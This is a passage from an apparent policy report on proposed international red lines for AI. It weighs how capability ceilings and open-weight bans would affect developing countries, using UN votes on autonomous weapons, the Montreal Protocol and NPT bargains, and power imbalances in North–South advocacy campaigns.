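Limits on behaviour require developers to train their systems to refuse. Some developers have already promised to go further. According to the campaign, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of a model with critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can test for forbidden behaviour by trying to provoke it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that nobody else will succeed.

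A capability ceiling would restrain only the few companies near it. Their investors would lose out first, followed by people who would have benefited from later models. Inspectors could look for the huge data centres that frontier training needs, but counting chips doesn't measure what a model can do.

The Red Lines organisers suggest that governments license advanced systems and that an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, audit them. Few developing countries could repeat those audits, so most would have to trust the inspectors. They could more easily check compliance with bans on particular uses. Kenyan journalists and lawyers, for example, can investigate whether Kenyan police are breaking such a ban.

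### What a pause does to a country 18 months behind

An example shows how a ceiling could affect a poorer country. Suppose the frontier advances by one point a month, and each new capability becomes affordable in a poor country 18 months after the leading companies reach it. When the frontier is at 100, the poor country is at 82. Governments then freeze the frontier for 12 months.

During the freeze, older models keep getting cheaper, so the poor country climbs to 94 and the gap narrows from 18 months to 6. But because the leading companies produced nothing new for a year, the poor country stays at 100 from month 18 to month 30 while the frontier moves on, and the gap returns to 18 months. Every capability above 100 arrives 12 months later than it would have without the freeze.

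Suppose governments also ban new open-weight models when the freeze begins. Local companies then have no new models to download and adapt, so the poor country has to wait for foreign companies to cut their prices, and the usual delay rises from 18 months to 30. The table compares the two cases.

| Months since the freeze began | Frontier | Poor country, open weights allowed | Gap | Poor country, open weights banned | Gap |
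|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 82 | 18 | 82 | 18 |
| 12 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 82 | 18 |
| 18 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 88 | 18 |
| 30 | 118 | 100 | 18 | 100 | 18 |
| 42 | 130 | 112 | 18 | 100 | 30 |

With the open-weight ban, the poor country gains nothing during the freeze, and the gap later grows to 30 months. Capabilities above 100 reach it 24 months late, with 12 months due to the freeze and 12 to the ban. The freeze delays progress once, but the poor country stays further behind for as long as the ban is in force.

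These figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. Companies could use the freeze to make existing models cheaper, which would shorten the 18-month wait, and they might advance faster afterwards by using research accumulated during the freeze. An open-weight ban would take some time to have an effect because nobody can recall models that people have already downloaded. The delay also depends on where the cap is set. A ban on superintelligence would delay nothing until frontier models came close to it, unless regulators chose a low threshold for triggering the ban.

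Some projects need open weights for reasons other than price. In 2023 Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, adapted Meta's Llama model to answer pregnant women's questions in Swahili. It needed the weights to retrain the model on its own data. Llama was far from the frontier, and a rule covering only the most dangerous new models would not affect a project like this.

Two of the campaign's examples could restrict open-weight models without mentioning them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't control who runs them, so a ban on "uncontrolled release" of agents with serious hacking abilities would in practice ban open-weight versions of those agents. The example about shutting systems down could affect more models, because a developer can't switch off copies on thousands of other people's computers. A strict regulator might conclude that no highly capable model may be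 open. A government that wants both red lines and cheap models should try to settle whether open weights are allowed before it signs.

### Votes on autonomous weapons

The best evidence on how developing countries vote concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on them in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. A resolution the next year set up a new forum for discussion and passed by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

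The 2025 resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists every country that voted against it or abstained. The table sorts these countries by UN regional group.

| Regional group | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Burundi | none |
| Asia-Pacific | North Korea | China, Iran, Saudi Arabia |
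| Latin America and the Caribbean | none | Argentina, Nicaragua |
| Eastern Europe | Belarus, Russia | Poland |
| Western Europe and others | Israel, United States | Türkiye |

Another 16 countries did not vote. Even so, only six G77 members other than China opposed the resolution or abstained. Support has hardly changed since. The latest resolution had 163 states in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups.

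Developing countries also co-sponsored the 2025 resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Austria and 30 co-sponsors, including Barbados, Brazil, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Vanuatu. Excluding the State of Palestine, as in the earlier counts, 18 of the 30 sponsors belong to the G77. Their representation ratio is 0.88, compared with 0.37 for Finland and Norway's call on frontier AI. Developing countries are willing to sign up to limits on AI in weapons.

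Regional groups had already called for a treaty. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration with a similar aim in Trinidad and Tobago that September, and West African governments followed with the Freetown Communiqué in April 2024.

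India's position has softened. It voted against the first resolution and abstained on the second, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre. It neither opposed the third nor abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

Support was much lower for a resolution on AI in the control of nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against. The United States had accepted the same principle in a 2024 joint statement with China, which the Red Lines organisers cite as an example of existing agreement.

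The United States also went from supporting a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 to opposing a similar one in 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The 2025 resolution provided only for informal meetings in Geneva. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports the American objection that the text risked leading to global governance.

### Whether the support is cheap

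States may have voted this way because their votes committed them to little. In 2021 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics, which the Red Lines organisers cite as proof that 193 states want to prohibit social scoring and mass surveillance. China joined in adopting it while running the world's largest network of surveillance cameras. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

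The Assembly also asked for very little in its resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2025 it encouraged further exchanges and asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of a possible instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots called this "a modest approach" and was disappointed that the resolution did not start negotiations.

The number of supporters falls as the commitment grows:

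- 164 countries voted for the 2025 resolution.
- 130 had said by August 2026 that they wanted a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).
- Nearly 100 backed negotiations on a binding ban at a conference in Geneva that November, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).
- Just over 70 had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft.
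- Seven formally proposed starting negotiations at the November conference.

These counts come from different dates and forums, so they don't track the same set of countries, and the conference covered only the convention's 128 parties. Still, the number of countries that had said they would negotiate on the available text was less than half the number that voted for the resolution.

Growth in support for a treaty has also nearly stopped. A hundred states supported one by autumn 2023, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023), and *The Political Landscape* (2025) reports 129 in April 2025. The total rose by one over the next 16 months.

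Governments could have committed themselves to a treaty at the November conference. Two months earlier, nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres asked the delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028.

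Much of this is because the convention's parties decide by consensus. One country can therefore block the rest, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Mexico and Panama were among the seven countries that had proposed negotiations, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Diplomats are very slow."

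But supporters had another option under Article 8 of the convention. Any party can propose a new protocol, and a majority (65 parties) can then convene a negotiating conference. By August, 66 parties had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the draft, on paper one more than needed. Russia could still have attended and obstructed, and some of the 66 may have seen no point in a treaty without the main military powers. Declaring readiness was also easier than deciding to go ahead over Russian and American objections.

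The abstentions also suggest that a state's position depends partly on how much it would have to give up. China, Iran and Türkiye, which make and export armed drones, abstained on each of the first three resolutions. Most of the Caribbean and Pacific states that co-sponsored the 2025 text have small armies or none.

Cost doesn't fully explain support for a ban. Pakistan has one of the world's largest armies and has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. It may expect India to get better autonomous weapons than its own, which would give it a self-interested but substantial reason to want a ban.

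Governments also don't support every non-binding text about AI. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance and development by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Paraguay voted against it. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part in the next global dialogue. If being non-binding were enough to win votes, this text should have passed as easily as the ones on weapons. The much larger majorities for limits on autonomous weapons probably reflect a real preference, though a weaker one than readers might infer from 164 votes.

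### Red lines proposed from the South

Campaign groups in developing countries mostly ask for limits on how AI is used. According to CADE, the Global South Alliance wants red lines for applications that violate human rights, and it wants governments to discuss moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. It also objects to "ethics dumping", in which companies test experimental AI in countries with few safeguards. A ban that applied only in Europe could make this worse by giving companies a reason to move their experiments to those countries.

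*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, makes a similar argument with a historical example. In the 1980s and 1990s, companies in rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker laws, until governments agreed on the Basel Convention to control the trade. The paper comes from young activists at Encode, the nonprofit that later backed the AI employees' statement on pacing. Most of them are in countries such as Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, India and Bangladesh. They ask for a global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons because, they argue, countries with fragile institutions and frequent conflicts are more easily destabilised. Their other four objectives concern safety institutes, development, human rights and bias, and none would cap capabilities.

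At least one African group has gone further and supported a capability limit. In September 2026, Nigeria's Media Rights Agenda, which is best known for defending journalists, signed a moratorium on frontier AI.

Governments of developing countries have come close to endorsing a cap on AI capabilities. Some signed the Seoul statement and Finland and Norway's call, which both concern dangerous capabilities, but neither proposes a halt. Pakistan's foreign minister went furthest in principle when he told the Security Council that humans must be able to limit future capabilities, but he named no limit.

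The argument about what governments would give up works differently for capability limits. Barbados could sign a ceiling on frontier training without restraining a single Barbadian company, whereas Kenya's police would lose a tool as soon as their government gave up spyware. If governments simply backed whichever limit took the least from them at the time, ceilings ought to be more popular than bans on surveillance. The drawbacks that ministers from Pakistan, Congo and Belize described to the UN, delayed technology and dependence on other countries' rules, come later. A ceiling with a fixed end date and an explicit exemption for most open-weight models would reduce those drawbacks, although the exemption would also leave more capable models in the hands of people who might misuse them.

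## Offering access in exchange for restraint

Besides softening the terms of an AI limit, the countries that want one could offer developing countries something in return for accepting it. Powerful countries did this in two earlier treaties. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, rich countries later paid poorer ones to stop using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers promised technology and eventual disarmament to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and many of those countries think the nuclear powers have not kept their promises.

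### Why India and China refused to join the ozone treaty

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These chemicals break down the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports that in the late 1980s rich countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but consumed 88 per cent of its CFCs. That was more than 20 times as much per person as in developing countries.

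The original treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply but offered them only vague promises of help. India and China refused to join. Both thought rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to solve it, and both had invested in the CFC industry. China had twelve CFC factories by 1989, and India had four. A Chinese environment official admitted that his country would suffer the most if the ozone layer broke down, but said that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would keep making the chemicals.

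Another worry for India was that about two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses. Many were barely profitable, and the government did not know how to find them all. India also feared having to buy substitutes from foreign companies such as DuPont, a prospect Indian critics called "green imperialism".

The two countries used little of the world's CFCs at the time, but rich countries could not save the ozone layer without them because they had over a third of the world's people and fast-growing demand. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the world's 1986 CFC production even if all four kept to the original terms.

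### The London terms

The treaty's members met in London in June 1990. There were 60 of them, responsible for over 90 per cent of production and consumption, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). India and China attended as outsiders. The amendment that the members adopted, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990), made a much better offer:

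- **Time.** Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main controlled substances per person each year could comply ten years later than rich countries.
- **Money.** Rich countries would finance a Multilateral Fund to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying, on top of their existing aid.
- **Technology.** Members would take "every practicable step" to transfer the best substitutes on fair terms.
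- **Control.** Rich and developing countries would have equal representation on the fund's executive committee. If members could not reach consensus on the fund, a decision needed a majority of each group.

The amendment also stated that developing countries' capacity to comply would depend on receiving the money and technology. A government that could not comply because the help had not come could notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered the case.

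Countries that stayed out faced penalties. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. Pfluger thinks this threat and the payments were both necessary to bring in India.

Some of the money depended on which countries joined. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said Britain would give at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers became members. At the end of the meeting, India's delegate said the new text met many of the country's concerns, and the Indian and Chinese delegations promised to recommend it at home. China announced its accession a year later, at a meeting where members also enlarged the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined in June 1992.

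Seventeen countries joined the treaty in the year after London, and every UN member state now belongs. By 2011 its 197 members had together cut their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 per cent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Success in the making* (2012). Developing countries had cut theirs by more than 87 per cent.

All this cost little. By 2025 the fund had paid out $3.9 billion, or about $110 million a year, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, and it has approved projects in 144 countries. The fund doesn't deserve all the credit, because the trade bans and cheaper substitutes pushed countries in the same direction.

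Developing countries still had reasons to complain. In *The phase continues* (1995), the Indian magazine Down To Earth objected that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out that it expected to cost the fund $2 billion. That expectation was never realistic, since the fund's budget for all countries from 1994 to 1996 was $510 million.

The latest shortfall is harder to excuse. AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's experts estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, mostly to replace coolants that warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat reported that members agreed on $695 million in November 2026, of which only $360 million was new money. Rich countries may feel less urgency now that the ozone layer is recovering.

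### What the nuclear powers promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an exchange. Under Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it. Under Article VI, all members, including the five nuclear powers, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race "at an early date" and towards disarmament, but the article sets no deadline. International inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons keep their promise, but nobody has the same authority to check whether the nuclear powers are disarming.

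The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, which the five recognised nuclear powers cite as evidence of good faith. But all five are modernising their weapons, and China is building more. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2000 the five agreed to thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including bringing a treaty banning nuclear tests into force early. That treaty is still not in force. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

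Countries without nuclear weapons have complaints about access to nuclear technology too. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which tightened the rules even for countries that had kept their promises. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested more bombs. A country like Indonesia, which had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons partly in exchange for this kind of trade, could see that India was allowed the trade without giving up its weapons.

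The non-nuclear countries had their best chance to enforce the bargain in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended. They agreed to extend it indefinitely in return for further promises, including a nuclear test ban. Since then they have had little leverage except the threat to withdraw, which could encourage their own neighbours to build bombs. Their frustration helped produce the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which none of the nuclear powers has joined.

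Most members have stayed in the treaty anyway, so a powerful country can break a promise without destroying an agreement. That should worry anyone who accepts a promise of future AI access in return for restraint now. Developing countries protected themselves much better in the ozone negotiations by securing a budget that members renew every three years, half the seats on the committee that spends it, and the right to fall behind on their commitments if the help did not come.

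### What countries have been offered on AI

The largest UN proposal is a Global Fund for AI capacity. In the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology, governments asked for options for the "innovative voluntary financing" of AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Secretary-General Guterres replied in July 2025 with a report on how every country could reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The options included computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships.

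UN Geneva (2026) reported that in February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion, less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue. It was still a proposal in September, when Congo's prime minister backed it at the General Assembly. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will probably have to raise most of the money.

Three billion dollars is about 60 cents for each person in the G77 outside China, or a fifth of the cost of Google's project in Visakhapatnam. It could still make a difference to researchers. Half of it would buy about 48,000 H100 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, and the other half could pay for buildings, power and staff.

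The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their own scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in Nairobi in February. They met in October to move it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes further AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, along with controlled sharing of computing power, algorithms and data.

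None of these funds would require a country to limit its AI, and recipients haven't offered to. The African Observatory on Responsible AI consulted experts across the continent for a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue. It asked for red lines grounded in human rights and for a global fund for computing power, particularly in fragile states. It presented these as separate requests because it believes Africans need both.

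Sharing the results of safety tests would be cheaper. The public repository that the Paris Call's signatories plan could help a government choose models, but only if somebody tests the models in the languages its people speak. The UN's scientific panel on AI pointed out in November that countries can do this testing themselves using test sets developed with native speakers, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

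Researchers have been more willing to treat access as part of a deal. Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources such as chips, sharing access to AI systems and sharing profits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, mention one form of profit-sharing, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if these became extraordinarily large. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing resources and technology could persuade countries far from the frontier to join a treaty.

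*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to proposing a full exchange. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The United States and its allies would build the most powerful models together. Users elsewhere might get access through the internet, perhaps from a licensed local company. The paper argues that rich countries would have a selfish reason to share, because misuse of AI in the Global South could threaten them too.

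| Proposal | Who would pay | What developing countries would get | What restraint they would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund | governments, companies and foundations, voluntarily | skills, data and computing power (target: $3 billion) | none |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | development agencies and investors | investment in African AI | none |
| African submission's computing fund | not specified | computing power, especially for fragile states | none as a condition |
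| Shared safety tests | governments and companies that run them | results for models they import | none |
| Windfall Clause | companies with extraordinary profits | money | none |
| "NPT for AI" | the importing countries, for their own chips | permission to buy advanced chips, perhaps access to models | certified rules on frontier AI |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | the treaty's members | security and access to AI infrastructure | monitored chips and a ceiling on training |

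None of these proposals both asks for restraint and sets a target sum. Nobody has yet offered developing countries anything like the London terms of the ozone deal. The "NPT for AI" mostly copies that deal's penalties, since it would threaten to withhold chips that countries can often buy today. India's old charge of "nuclear apartheid" would apply fairly well to it.

### Substitutes and grace periods

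Most experts now see the ozone treaty as a fortunate case whose success has rarely been repeated, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*. The usual explanation, that substitutes for CFCs already existed, is only partly true, because the prospect of a limit led to much of the technology that made it affordable. DuPont had stopped looking for most substitutes in the early 1980s and started again in 1986, when regulation looked likely. By 1988 it was announcing competitively priced substitutes for some uses.

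Limits on frontier AI could encourage companies to develop safer or more specialised systems, much as the Montreal Protocol encouraged substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. But refrigerator buyers did not care which chemical cooled their food, while a health ministry that wants the most capable model for drug research would notice if it got a weaker one. The protocol's fund could also calculate what it cost to convert a factory, whereas nobody can calculate the "incremental cost" of losing a medicine that a forbidden model might have discovered.

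A ten-year grace period would be much riskier for AI than it was for CFCs. At 0.3 kg per person, India and China could together have used about 600,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, around half of world use in 1986. Rich countries could tolerate this because each extra tonne did limited damage and the total would eventually fall. If the danger is that a single AI system escapes human control, one exempt country could undo the entire agreement. Developing countries could safely have a grace period for paperwork, inspections or bans on particular products, but not for a ceiling on training meant to prevent a catastrophe.

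### When the benefit is also the danger

A company that receives an ozone-friendly coolant can't use it to make CFCs, but a recipient of advanced chips could use them for the kind of AI training a treaty is meant to limit. If the UN fund bought 48,000 H100s, a single training run using all of them would pass the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about twelve hours. The nuclear powers had the same problem with the Canadian reactor in India, because they wanted to share the technology without enabling its other uses.

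Donors can reduce this danger by keeping the chips in a shared centre and watching for large training runs, or by offering access to a model over the internet and keeping the weights. The supplier can then monitor use and cut off anyone who misuses the system, but it can also cut people off for other reasons. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, though India had not. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

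So the access that is safest for the supplier is also the easiest to take away, and a government would be unwise to give up its own AI plans for it without some guarantee. The ozone fund's voting rule could be a model. Suppliers could suspend access immediately in an emergency, but a committee with equal numbers of supplier and recipient countries would have to approve any suspension longer than, say, 30 days. American companies and Congress would probably dislike this.

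### Countries with little to give up

India and China got good terms in 1990 because they could have ruined the ozone treaty. Few developing countries could ruin an AI agreement today. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China would sign, and that the remaining countries would be much less able to develop frontier AI. On those assumptions, rich countries have little selfish reason to offer a country like Malawi access in exchange for restraint.

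The ozone fund followed the same logic, approving $3.7 billion for countries that used large amounts of the chemicals and $350 million for those that used little. If AI payments worked this way, India and the United Arab Emirates, with their gigawatt data centres, could ask for a great deal, and Barbados for almost nothing. Payments based on the ability to cause trouble could also encourage countries to acquire that ability. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories could earn credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, and some apparently made extra refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy.

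Smaller countries could offer to admit inspectors, report large purchases of chips and refuse to host developers who are evading the rules elsewhere. Governments that mainly want to prevent a catastrophe would offer access first to the countries where those developers are most likely to go, while campaigners who care about legitimacy would have a reason to include the other smaller countries too.

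The benefit offered also has to be useful to the countries that receive it. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, Proenca (2026) argues that the poorest countries would gain little from AI that only does office work. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, most people work in agriculture, and the country lacks roads, trucks, medicines and houses. Proenca thinks poor countries should try to own more of the machines that produce such things, but that this could become harder if AI investment in rich countries raises the cost of borrowing.

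Proenca writes about growth rather than treaties, but the argument suggests a different kind of offer. Cheap loans for power lines, farm machinery and drug factories would probably help Congo more than a subscription to a frontier model, and would be much less likely to help anyone train a dangerous model. They would also cost far more than $3 billion.

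## Power inside North–South campaign partnerships

Who writes a campaign's demands determines whether it asks rich countries for power lines in Congo or for cheap access to a frontier model. In international campaigns, an organisation in Europe or North America usually writes them, even when many member groups come from developing countries. This can happen without anyone intending it, because Northern members tend to have more money and more staff near the UN, and they often know the diplomats personally.

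### How local groups reshape their causes

Around 2000, film stars and benefit concerts supported the Tibetans, while the Uighurs, who had similar grievances against the Chinese government, had almost no foreign support. In *Merchants of Morality* (2002), the political scientist Clifford Bob attributed this difference to competition. Thousands of local groups want the backing of a few large "gatekeeper" organisations, such as Amnesty International and Greenpeace, which can investigate a distant group's claims and give it credibility. The gatekeepers have their own missions and reputations to protect, so a local group does better if it presents its cause as one they already work on.

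Bob's main example is the Ogoni, a people of perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 in Nigeria's oil-producing Niger Delta. They had long complained that the federal government took the oil revenue and gave minorities like them little in return. When they approached Greenpeace, Amnesty and others in the early 1990s, the organisations turned them down because the case seemed unsubstantiated, complicated and too political. The Ogoni leader Ken Saro-Wiwa then shifted his emphasis from minority rights to Shell's pollution. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club soon provided money, equipment and introductions to Western governments and journalists. But once the Ogoni were famous, some of their supporters were dismayed that few people abroad had heard much about their original demand for political autonomy.

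Mexico's Zapatista rebels similarly dropped an early call for socialism that had attracted nobody, and won foreign admirers with their indigenous identity and their attacks on free trade. Two years later, another armed group in southern Mexico demanded an old-fashioned communist revolution and got little attention.

The leaders who succeed abroad usually speak good English and understand Western protest traditions, so they often resemble their foreign audience more than their own followers. Bob also thinks the most democratic movements may get the least help, because foreign backers avoid groups that argue in public.

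Bob chose these cases to illustrate the argument, so they don't show how often groups change their demands or how often doing so works. The Ogoni were not deceiving anyone, since the pollution was real and Saro-Wiwa chose the strategy. But when groups change their demands, foreign supporters may press for the wrong remedy. *Advocacy in Conflict*, edited by Alex de Waal and reviewed in *Beyond Good Intentions*, makes this criticism of the campaign to regulate "conflict minerals", aimed mainly at Congo. It argues that the demand was politically attractive but unworkable and counterproductive in practice.

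### The organisations that decide which issues count

A local group can do everything Bob describes and still fail if no gatekeeper adopts its issue. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter (2011) asked why campaigners had secured bans on some weapons while ignoring at least as many comparable ones. Carpenter concluded that the best-connected organisations in a network largely decide which issues campaigners take up, more than governments or the activists who first raise an issue. Carpenter made the same argument in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *On Why There is No International Law Against Using Very Large Rocks* (2011): "it matters which organizations take up the issue".

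Autonomous weapons, one of the neglected issues in the article, soon provided a test. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, a few specialists had been warning about these weapons since 2004, and other campaigners had almost completely ignored them. Human Rights Watch published a report on them in 2012, and in April 2013 a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots outside the British Parliament.

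Human Rights Watch was probably not the only cause, because armed drones had become much more familiar between 2004 and 2012. Carpenter and three colleagues later asked people who work in these networks how the central organisations choose issues. *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) reports that focus group participants named five sets of factors. When judging particular issues, participants most consistently brought up the nature of the issue and the relations between organisations in the network.

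Gatekeepers exclude people in the North too. Most of the specialists whom other campaigners ignored for eight years were academics in rich countries. But a British professor can get a meeting at Human Rights Watch much more easily than an activist in Lahore.

### The landmine campaign

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines is the usual model for bringing ordinary people into arms control. In December 1997, five years after the campaign started, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Jody Williams, the campaign's coordinator, called it a grassroots movement in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999).

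In *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines* (2000), Kenneth Anderson argued that democracy cannot exist at the global level. Anderson is a law professor who had earlier run the arms division of Human Rights Watch, one of the founders of the campaign to ban landmines. He disagreed with the many lawyers and diplomats who thought that admitting NGOs to the negotiations had made international law more democratic because the treaty came "from below". In his view, the treaty strengthened a transnational elite of activists and officials at the expense of national and local politics, where people can vote.

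*'Emailed applications are preferred'* (Beier 2003) reports that the landmine campaign had more than 1,300 member organisations in over 90 countries, but its six founders were all American, British, French or German, and none of those countries had a mine problem. Members in mined countries mostly cleared mines, helped victims and lobbied their own governments, while the coordinators and larger Northern members worked across borders and with the UN. Campaign organisers recalled that they expanded widely in Asia and Africa only after the network was established in the North.

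Beier's article takes its title from two job advertisements that the campaign published in late 2000. Applicants needed a university degree, strong English and good computer skills, and were told to apply to an address in Washington, preferably by email. Beier accepts that people who deal with the UN need most of these skills. But the requirements excluded most people who lived near minefields, few of whom had the internet access to see the advertisements.

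This evidence shows who held the central jobs, but it doesn't show that a campaign run from Cambodia would have asked for a different treaty. The campaign also became more open over time, and national campaigns in Afghanistan, Cambodia, Kenya and South Africa had seats on its steering committee before the treaty was finished. Yet at the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize ceremony, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian survivor, accepted the campaign's award, while Rae McGrath, a Briton, and Williams, an American, gave the lectures.

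More Southern staff and committee seats would largely answer Beier's criticism but not Anderson's. Anderson would see them as adding Southern members to the same unelected elite.

### Money and paperwork

Few campaigns publish how they divide their money between Northern and Southern members, but the aid sector has measured this for a decade. In a 2016 set of reforms called the Grand Bargain, governments, UN agencies and large charities promised that by 2020 at least 25 per cent of their humanitarian funding would go to local and national organisations "as directly as possible". The share that went directly was 3.4 per cent in 2020 and fell to 1.8 per cent by mid-2023, according to Devex's *Why the 'Grand Bargain' failed to deliver its promise of local funding*.

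These figures slightly overstate the failure. Development Initiatives explains that the target also counts money that passes through one intermediary, and that many organisations don't publish what they pass on. It also reported a significant increase in funding to local groups because of large direct allocations. But ALNAP's later *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2025* found "stagnation and reversal", and Devex's *These 5 questions will define the future of aid in 2026* says direct funding to local groups has stagnated.

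According to a summary on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, 17 of 22 government donors said they had strategies for funding local groups or planned to adopt them. But most donors said they could not fund such groups directly.

Reporting duties help explain why donors prefer to fund large Northern organisations. If every grant requires 20 days of accounts, audits and progress reports, and each day costs $100, the $2,000 total is 10 per cent of a $20,000 grant but only 0.1 per cent of a $2 million one. The donor also has to read the reports, so it would much rather give one large grant to an organisation in London than a hundred small ones in Africa. The London organisation then divides the money among its partners and checks their accounts. A Ugandan group that disagrees with the London organisation at a campaign meeting may therefore be disagreeing with the people who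 will decide on its next grant.

### Getting into the room

Southern governments also have trouble being heard. The best figures come from Article 36, a British nonprofit that works on weapons, which collected participant lists and statements from 13 disarmament forums between 2010 and 2014. The low-income group in Article 36's *Women and multilateral disarmament forums* (2015) consists mainly of countries with a national income of less than $1,005 per person in 2010.

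Thomas Nash, in *Technologies of violence and global inequality*, reports from these data that the poorer a country was, the less likely it was to attend a meeting, speak or hold office there. The gap was widest in committees and sessions on specific issues. On average, only 1 per cent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's low-income members made a statement in such sessions. Minor (2016), in *Disarmament, development and patterns of marginalisation in international forums*, reports that civil society groups from developing countries were also significantly marginalised.

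At a UN working group on nuclear disarmament in 2016, Article 36's *State participation at the UN nuclear talks* counted who had spoken by the end of the May session:

| Income group | Share of countries that spoke |
|---|---|
| Low | 15% |
| Lower middle | 24% |
| Upper middle | 40% |
| High | 40% |

Countries that rely on nuclear weapons for their defence were 14 per cent of all states and made 29 per cent of the national statements.

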